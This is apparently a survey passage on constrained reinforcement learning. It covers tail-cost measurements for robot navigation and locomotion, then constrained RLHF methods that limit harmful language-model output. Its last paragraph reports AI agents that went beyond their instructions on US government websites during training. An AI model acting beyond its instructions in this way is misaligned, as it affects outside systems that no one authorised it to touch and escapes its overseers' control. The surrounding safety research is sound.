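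None of these studies tests this effect directly. WCSAC's near-zero cost and return on the Goal task are consistent with it, as is the steep loss of return for Lee and colleagues' agent on Button, but a low return can also mean that the task can't be done well within the limit. Canary's result on IcyLake is easier to interpret because CVaR-CPO earned 0.93 there with a violation rate of about 2 percent, while Canary earned 0.67. The designer's requirement therefore can't explain most of Canary's lost reward, though the cause could equally be the strict inequality or a lack of exploration.

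BCPPO discourages unfamiliar actions by design, because critics tend to disagree most where they have little data. Hou and colleagues also tried rewarding disagreement instead, as some exploration methods do. This raised the cost of the worst episodes on the navigation tasks, most clearly on Push, but made almost no difference on Hopper.

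## A 2026 measurement of the worst tenth of episodes

The studies of WCSAC, Canary and Sauté RL used different tasks, cost limits and tail measures, so it is hard to tell from them how high the cost of the worst episodes is under ordinary constrained training. In an October 2026 preprint, Tetteh and Fleming applied the same tail measure to several standard algorithms, then tried to bring the tail within the limit without losing reward. They largely succeeded with simulated running and walking robots but failed on every navigation task.

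### One test for five algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming trained each policy for one million steps in Safety-Gymnasium, then ran it for 100 test episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They averaged the ten highest episode costs to estimate the CVaR of the worst tenth. They call a policy *tail-safe* if this average is at most 25, the limit they also apply to the mean. In the test, the policy always took the central value for its actions instead of drawing them at random around that value, as it did in training. Every navigation episode had a new layout.

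| Task | Algorithm | Worst tenth | Multiple of the limit | Mean cost | Return | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
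| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |

No algorithm was tail-safe on any task. The highest multiple of the limit, 18.2, comes from a single run. But in a later comparison on the same task, three SAC-Lagrangian runs averaged 475, or 19 times the limit. These agents had a return of about zero, so the most extreme tail comes from agents that had not learned the task.

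The mean cost also exceeds the limit of 25 in eight of the nine rows. Only CPO met the limit on average but had an unsafe tail, with its ten worst episodes accounting for about 73 percent of its total cost. However, CPO's mean and tail costs are both averages over three runs. Two runs with zero cost and a third with a mean of 57 and a tail of 417 would give the same averages, so the table doesn't prove that any single CPO policy was safe on average and unsafe in the tail.

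The 18 such policies that Hou and colleagues found are firmer evidence because each is a single trained policy. But the tails in their comparison were milder. For every method and task, the costliest of 20 test episodes had at most about three times the mean cost, whereas Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tails were 2.3 to 10.2 times the mean. The difference may arise because Hou and colleagues used an artificial cost that every action increases a little.

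Training was also short, at one million steps, whereas many Safety Gym studies train for ten million. If an algorithm collects 20,000 steps per update, one million steps allow only 50 updates, and a multiplier that rises by 0.035 each time reaches at most 1.75. Some of the Lagrangian agents may therefore have been tested before the penalty was large enough to enforce the cost limit.

### Four ways to tighten the constraint

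Tetteh and Fleming next tried stronger constraints in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1. They trained each configuration only once. The runs fall into four families:

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A critic learns the worst danger ahead. Its training target is the larger of the current violation (0 or 1) and the discounted value of the next state. In some versions, the policy maximizes reward where the critic predicts safety and minimizes danger everywhere else.
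- **Budget as state (4 runs).** The agent observes its remaining allowance, as in Sauté RL.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The multiplier responds to the tail of the ten most recent episodes instead of the average cost. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so some runs used the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation instead.
- **Quantile critic (9 runs).** A network predicts 32 points on the distribution of future cost for each state and action, and the policy is trained to lower the average of the highest ones.

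Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use a multiplier of the third kind:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_{\text{measured}} - d)\big).$$

They update it from measured episode costs so that errors in the critic's predictions can't distort it.

In all four families, strengthening the penalty pushed the return towards zero, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming ran the full 100-episode test on 17 PointGoal1 policies, including an unconstrained one, and none was tail-safe. Among the methods with a multiplier, only those with a multiplier near zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far above the limit. On PointButton1, the return stayed near zero at every setting, and the tail cost ranged from 200 to 420.

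A robot that earns nothing can still have such high-cost episodes because, when it no longer pursues its task, it can drift into a hazard and stay there, adding 1 to the cost at every step. One of Tetteh and Fleming's later runs, with only two hazards on the floor, fits this explanation. The robot's return was −0.4 and it stayed within the cost limit in 94 of 100 episodes, yet the ten worst episodes had an average cost of 116.2. The six episodes above the limit must therefore have averaged at least 177.

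Tetteh and Fleming suggest another reason for the failures. If hazards lie where the robot has to go, a penalty can't discourage the dangerous moves without also discouraging the useful ones.

### Exploring with optimistic estimates

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly whether a tail constraint discourages useful exploration. They used a small maze with two paths to the goal and a cost limit of 5. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always has a cost of 4. With a guard in 15 percent of episodes, the short path has an average cost of 4.7, which meets a limit on average cost. However, its cost in the worst twentieth of episodes is 20, so an agent with a limit on that twentieth should take the long path.

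WCSAC found the long path in six of ten runs, but in three when the guard appeared in only 10 percent of episodes. McCarthy and colleagues show that the agent could get stuck taking neither path. They attribute this to an overestimate of the long path's cost, which discouraged exploration.

Their own method, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic), explores with a separate policy. It trains several critics for reward and several for tail cost, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of missing experience. If $\mu$ is the critics' average prediction and $\sigma$ is their spread, the exploring policy uses

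$$\hat Q_R = \mu_R + \beta_R\,\sigma_R, \qquad \hat Q_C = \mu_C - \beta_C\,\sigma_C,$$

where $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ set the degree of optimism. ORAC then shifts each action a limited distance in the direction that most increases $\hat Q_R - \bar\lambda\,\hat Q_C$, with

$$\bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\ \lambda - (d - \hat Q_C)\big).$$

Suppose the limit is 10, $\lambda$ is 3, and the critics predict a tail cost of 12 with a spread of 4. With $\beta_C = 1$, the optimistic estimate is 8, so the weight on cost drops to 1. If all the critics agreed on 12, the weight would rise to 5. The agent therefore takes more risk where its cost estimates are less certain. In the maze, ORAC found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight with the rarer one.

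McCarthy and colleagues also tested ORAC on PointGoal1, where their results partly conflict with those of Tetteh and Fleming. They shortened the episodes to 400 steps and set a cost limit of 10, which allows the same cost per step as a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps. ORAC had a return of 32.8, and its worst quarter of episodes had an average cost of 10.0. SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 35.1, but its worst quarter averaged 31.0. ORAC therefore kept the average cost of its worst quarter at about the limit, with a return less than 7 percent below SAC-Lagrangian's. WCSAC did almost as well (32.1 and 10.6), so optimism contributed little on this task. On PointButton1, ORAC's worst quarter averaged 12.7, slightly above the limit.

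The worst quarter is a milder test than the worst tenth, because if the worst quarter averages 10, the worst tenth can average anything from 10 to 25. ORAC's average of 10.0 had a standard deviation of 2.9 across ten runs, so some runs must have exceeded the limit. McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps, five times as long as Tetteh and Fleming, and increased the simulator's time step to speed up learning. Longer training might have helped some of the methods that failed in the 2026 study.

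### Success in locomotion, failure in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC into OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC). It keeps the optimistic exploration and penalizes the worst quarter of predicted costs, but it shifts actions by a fixed amount and trains its critics more often on costly steps. It also holds the multiplier constant within each task, because an adaptive one was unstable in a single test run. The training updates therefore don't use the limit of 25, which only informs the designer's choice of multiplier.

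The next table gives the return and the average cost of the worst tenth. Most results are averages over three runs.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868; 0 | 3,255; 597 | 3,146; 581 |
| Hopper | 877; 1.0 | 1,164; 97 | 517; 18 |
| Ant | 2,656; 0.9 | 2,909; 6.1 | 171; 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 10.7 | 1,273; 6.8 | 551; 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6; 358 | −0.2; 475 | 5.5; 297 |
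| PointButton1 | 1.2; 397 | −2.6; 245 | 7.0; 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7; 468 | −0.3; 331 | 4.0; 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1; 204 | 0.0; 76 | 0.6; 396 |

On the four locomotion tasks, where the constraint is a speed limit, OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a tail of 28.3. No method was tail-safe on the four navigation tasks. Two more cases of a safe mean with an unsafe tail occurred on PointPush1, where OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and SAC-Lagrangian a mean of 8. In both cases, the ten worst episodes account for nearly all of the cost.

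The locomotion results don't depend on OQ-SAC's special features. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the average, was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d. Tetteh and Fleming also removed OQ-SAC's tail penalty and its optimistic exploration on HalfCheetah and Hopper, separately but never together. Both reduced versions were tail-safe in every run, and on Hopper they earned more reward than the full method (1,246 and 1,162 versus 877). All versions kept a fixed multiplier, so a well-chosen constant penalty may be enough on these tasks.

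Training with a stricter average limit also produced tail-safe policies in some cases. With a limit of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a return of 1,693. With a limit of 5, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were both tail-safe on Hopper, with returns of 1,000 and 1,319. No limit that Tetteh and Fleming tried made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe on HalfCheetah. They ran each setting once and reported the best of three limits, so these results show only that ordinary methods can find safe policies. Their version of WCSAC was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant but not on Hopper or Walker2d. It used a multiplier of 5, compared with 20 to 30 for OQ-SAC, so the weaker penalty may explain part of the gap between the two methods.

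### Are safe and rewarding episodes the explanation?

Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable when a policy often produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5 percent of Walker2d episodes, with a median return above 2,900 on both. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. Some safe episodes earned a lot on PointButton1, but only 7 percent of episodes there were safe.

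This explanation is partly circular. If the ten worst of 100 episodes have an average cost of at most 25, at least one of them has a cost of 25 or less, and so do the 90 lower-cost episodes. Every tail-safe policy in this test therefore has at least 91 safe episodes, and if its return is also high, most of those episodes must be rewarding. Predicting whether a tail can be controlled would require measuring the safe episodes of a different policy beforehand, such as an unconstrained one.

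Frequent safe and rewarding episodes also don't guarantee a safe tail. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 while keeping everything else about OQ-SAC the same, with one run per setting:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | Return in those episodes | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
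| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With one hazard, 90 percent of episodes were safe and earned as much reward as the rest, but the cost of the worst tenth still exceeded the limit. The share of safe episodes was almost the same with four hazards as with 16, but the cost of the worst tenth was nearly five times as high with 16.

The penalty in this test was also weak. The multiplier was 0.06, so the penalty for one step in a hazard cancelled the reward from about two average steps. On HalfCheetah, the penalty for one step above the speed limit cancelled the reward from about nine. With one, four or eight hazards, safe episodes received about as much reward as unsafe ones, so the agent may have been safe mainly when no hazard was in its way. Tetteh and Fleming did not try a stronger penalty in this test, though it might have produced a tail-safe policy with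 one hazard.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of task type from that of cost structure, because the tail was controllable in every locomotion task and in no navigation task. The hazard test could have separated the two if it had found a safe setting. McCarthy and colleagues' experiment with a building's energy use falls outside both groups. In that experiment, ORAC kept the worst twentieth of episodes within the limit despite random power cuts (702.8 against a limit of 720), but its return was −1,299, compared with −606 for SAC-Lagrangian.

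### Navigation tasks with safer episodes

In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) found navigation tasks where nearly every episode can be safe and rewarding. Their method compares the episode costs in each batch with a distribution that the designer considers safe. If the two are similar enough, the next update maximizes reward. Otherwise, it only lowers the cost. With a limit of 25, episodes in the default reference distribution with costs between 0 and 25 average about 7, so the method can start lowering costs well before the average episode cost reaches the limit.

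Chemingui and colleagues trained each method for ten million steps in six runs. Over the last fifth of training, they recorded the share of episodes within a limit of 25 and the average return in those episodes.

| Task | CPO: within the limit, return | SteinGate: within the limit, return |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8%, 19.2 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7%, 22.9 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5%, 47.2 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
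| CarCircle1 | 57.8%, 18.2 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

Safety roughly halved the return on the two Goal tasks, which agrees with Tetteh and Fleming's finding that the tail is hard to control there without losing reward. Tangri and Calliess measured an even larger loss of return for Canary on PointGoal. However, SteinGate lost only 2 to 8 percent of its return on the Circle tasks, so navigation itself is unlikely to be the obstacle.

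These shares don't show that SteinGate's policies were tail-safe, because they don't measure how far an episode exceeded the limit. SteinGate also treats a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 500. On PointCircle1, 0.8 percent of episodes were above the limit. If the rest of the worst tenth cost 20 each, the tail would be unsafe if the episodes above the limit averaged more than about 83.

The presence or absence of moving hazards could explain both sets of results. The speed limit and the boundary in Circle are the same in every episode, but the hazards in Goal and Button move. Sauté RL's results fit this pattern. It kept nearly every episode safe in Sootla and colleagues' Car Goal test, which had a fixed hazard, but only 56 percent of episodes within the limit in Chemingui and colleagues' tests on PointGoal1. None of these studies compares fixed and moving hazards directly, and ORAC's results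 suggest that moving hazards make the tail harder, but not impossible, to control.

### Violations while the policy was learning

Tetteh and Fleming's test covers 100 episodes after training, but none of the roughly 1,000 full-length episodes in which a navigation policy learned. OQ-SAC begins with 10,000 random steps and then collects data with optimistically shifted actions, while the test uses the policy without the shift. Since optimism lowers the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, the policy that collects the data may well be more dangerous than the one tested. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration.

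Tetteh and Fleming also show learning curves for the 38 runs with stronger constraints, but some logs contain only average costs, so the tail during training can't be reconstructed for every family. Running 100 full-length test episodes after each of 50 policy updates to measure the tail would add five million steps to a training run of one million. That is feasible in a simulator, but on a physical robot the test episodes would expose people and equipment to unsafe policies.

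## Safe RLHF, which limits harmful output while training language models

A language model can also cause harm, for example by explaining how to commit a crime or revealing private information. Researchers have limited such output with the same kind of constraint they use for robots. They add it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of adapting a chatbot to people's preferences. In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt (a user's question or instruction), and a separate neural network learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that this network scores highly.

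Training a language model on a single score means combining helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organized answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. Their method therefore collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and treats harm as a cost with a limit.

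### Two judgements, two models

Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime, and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on 69 percent of helpfulness judgements and 67 percent of safety judgements, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

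A *reward model* learns from the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* from the harm rankings. If two answers $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$ have costs $C(x,y)$ and $C(x,y')$, the cost model predicts that a person will find $y$ more harmful with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(x,y)-C(x,y'))}}.$$

A cost difference of 2 gives a probability of 88 percent. Comparisons alone don't determine where zero lies, because adding 5 to the cost of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the cost model to give positive costs to answers labelled unsafe and negative costs to those labelled safe.

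Ideally, every possible answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason why many methods limit an average. Limiting the average is still common, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard objective.

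Safe RLHF enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, as in Safety Gym, but updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C - d),$$

where $\bar C$ is a moving average of recent costs, $d$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and an excess of 5, one update raises a multiplier of 1 to 1.22, but a multiplier of 0.1 only to 0.102. Dai and colleagues expect the multiplier to reflect changes in harm rapidly, but after a long safe period it may be so small that it responds very slowly.

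### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. In each round, they collected answers from the current model, had annotators judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model under the constraint. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that provoked harmful answers, a practice called red teaming, and added these to the training data. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

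On a set of test prompts, the share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. People also preferred the final model's answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But these results don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because each round also added new data.

Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier when judged by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model.

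### What changes from robotics

Safety Gym's simulator records exactly when a robot enters a hazard, whereas a cost model only estimates harm. The cost model that Dai and colleagues used to compare the three rounds correctly classified 86 percent of test answers as safe or unsafe and ranked 70 percent of pairs. Training can therefore favour answers whose harm the cost model underestimates.

Each prompt works like a separate short episode in which the model writes one answer and receives one cost at the end. The limit applies to the average cost across both harmless and dangerous requests.

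Finally, costs can be negative, so very safe answers can offset very harmful ones. Unlike in Safety Gym, a limit on the average therefore puts no ceiling on the cost of the worst tenth. Suppose users send five prompts equally often to two models:

| Prompt | Cost of model A's answer | Cost of model B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe for bread | −8 | −2 |
| Summary of a news story | −6 | −2 |
| Question about a medicine | −5 | −1 |
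| Request for an insult | −3 | −1 |
| Request for a poison | 12 | −1 |
| **Average** | **−2** | **−1.4** |

Both models meet a limit of 0, although model A helps with the poison. Under a stricter limit of −2, model A still passes but model B fails, even though all of model B's answers are safe. Lowering the limit therefore doesn't reliably remove the harmful answer, because model A could meet a stricter limit by making its bread recipe safer still.

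### Penalizing each harmful answer

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem *safety compensation* and show that it occurs in practice. They started with a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make the model safer.

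Their method, RePO, penalizes the average of the positive costs alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big].$$

This is 2.4 for model A and 0 for model B, and safe answers cannot offset harmful ones. During training, the model learns to be more helpful from every answer but learns to reduce harm only from unsafe ones. The weight on harm grows, up to a cap, whenever a batch contains unsafe answers, and it never falls.

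Peng and colleagues compared the final models in two ways. Their cost model scored answers to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4 judged answers to a largely different set.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
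| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama results are the fairer comparison, because Peng and colleagues trained the models for both methods themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used a published Safe RLHF model. With Llama, Safe RLHF's average cost was well below zero, but almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe. Under a tenth of RePO's answers were unsafe, and RePO slightly raised the helpfulness score, which Safe RLHF lowered.

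RePO is designed to make nearly every answer safe, but GPT-4 judged about three in ten of its answers unsafe. This gap shows that a high safety score from the cost model used in training may not carry over to other prompts and judges. It doesn't measure the cost model's error, because the prompts differed.

### High confidence in the average

A model can also appear to meet an average limit only because the sample of prompts was favourable. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, it adds a safety margin to the estimated average cost, which is larger when costs vary more or there are fewer samples. It then tests the finished model on prompts held back from training. From $n$ test costs with mean $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, it calculates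 the upper bound

$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t$ depends on the required confidence. If the bound is above the limit, HC-RLHF returns no model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$, which the designer chooses. The proof assumes that the test average is normally distributed and that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that algorithms of this type can certify the models they return but can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

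The guarantee doesn't rule out safety compensation. If 1,000 test prompts had the same mix of costs as model A's five, the mean cost would be −2 and the standard deviation about 7.2. With $\delta = 0.1$, the upper bound would be about −1.7. With a limit of 0, model A would pass the test even though one in five of its answers is harmful.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, just under the permitted 10 percent. Every model also passed the held-out test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe models. In a separate experiment with one trial per limit, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but failed at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

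These limits are hard to interpret because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. An average cost below zero therefore needn't mean that people would consider the answers safe. In a separate evaluation on 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

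### Limits on the most harmful answers

Chittepu also led a 2026 study that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model with the model from which training started. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{start}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq \ge \kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost below which a share $q$ of a model's answers falls, $w$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Putting all the weight on the highest costs targets the CVaR.

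However, the formula counts only improvements. Suppose $w$ is equal everywhere and $\kappa$ is 10, the value used in the experiments. If costs fall by 12 across the lower nine tenths of the distribution and rise by 50 in the worst tenth, the left-hand side is 10.8, so the model passes. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that risk is guaranteed to fall only if no part of the distribution gets worse, and they expect this condition to hold approximately by the end of training. Placing the weight on the tail would prevent this failure, because the tail would then have to improve.

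A model of 3 billion parameters was trained three times with each of seven weightings. The version targeting CVaR gave safe answers 97 percent of the time according to the cost model, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF. It lowered the cost of the most harmful answers, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and its answers were less helpful. The version targeting VaR did worse than Safe RLHF on safety, averaging only 88 percent safe answers, and varied widely between runs.

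The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6 percent of prompts and more harmful on 24.9 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A version that used all costs but gave more weight to higher ones had a larger lead, 30.4 percent to 20.7 percent. This suggests that emphasizing the tail may be better than ignoring all other costs.

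*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead focuses on the worst answers to each prompt. (This is a different Liu from those who developed OptPess-LP and Interior-point Policy Optimization.) The method samples several answers per prompt and estimates the average score of the worst fraction. It varies this fraction during training, so users can later choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it. In tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, one adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each level of caution.

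This approach protects against rare bad answers to the same prompt, but it averages across prompts. If the worst quarter of answers scores 6 on one prompt and −4 on another, the objective is 1, so a high score on one prompt can offset a low score on another. The approach also maximizes a score without imposing a constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining the language model and instead balances reward against cost while the model generates answers.

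### Harm during training

Most of these results describe finished models. Dai and colleagues plotted the average cost and the multiplier during the first round but measured the share of harmful answers only after each round. In their experiments on safety compensation, Peng and colleagues counted unsafe answers in each training batch and found that RePO reduced them as training progressed. The main evaluations of HC-RLHF and RAD cover only final models. HC-RLHF's guarantee would hold even if the model produced thousands of harmful answers during training.

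Harmful output during training may be acceptable for a model that only writes text, because the cost model can score a harmful answer without anyone reading it. A robot that enters a real hazard, by contrast, creates danger as soon as it does so. People are still exposed to harmful text when they label the data. Dai and colleagues employed 70 annotators and held regular meetings to help them cope with stress.

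A model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that sends messages, may affect outside systems before anyone scores its answer. The Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Safe RLHF assigns its cost only after the answer is complete, which is too late to stop a harmful action taken along the way. Preventing such an action requires a check before the model uses the tool, as a shield checks a robot's next movement.
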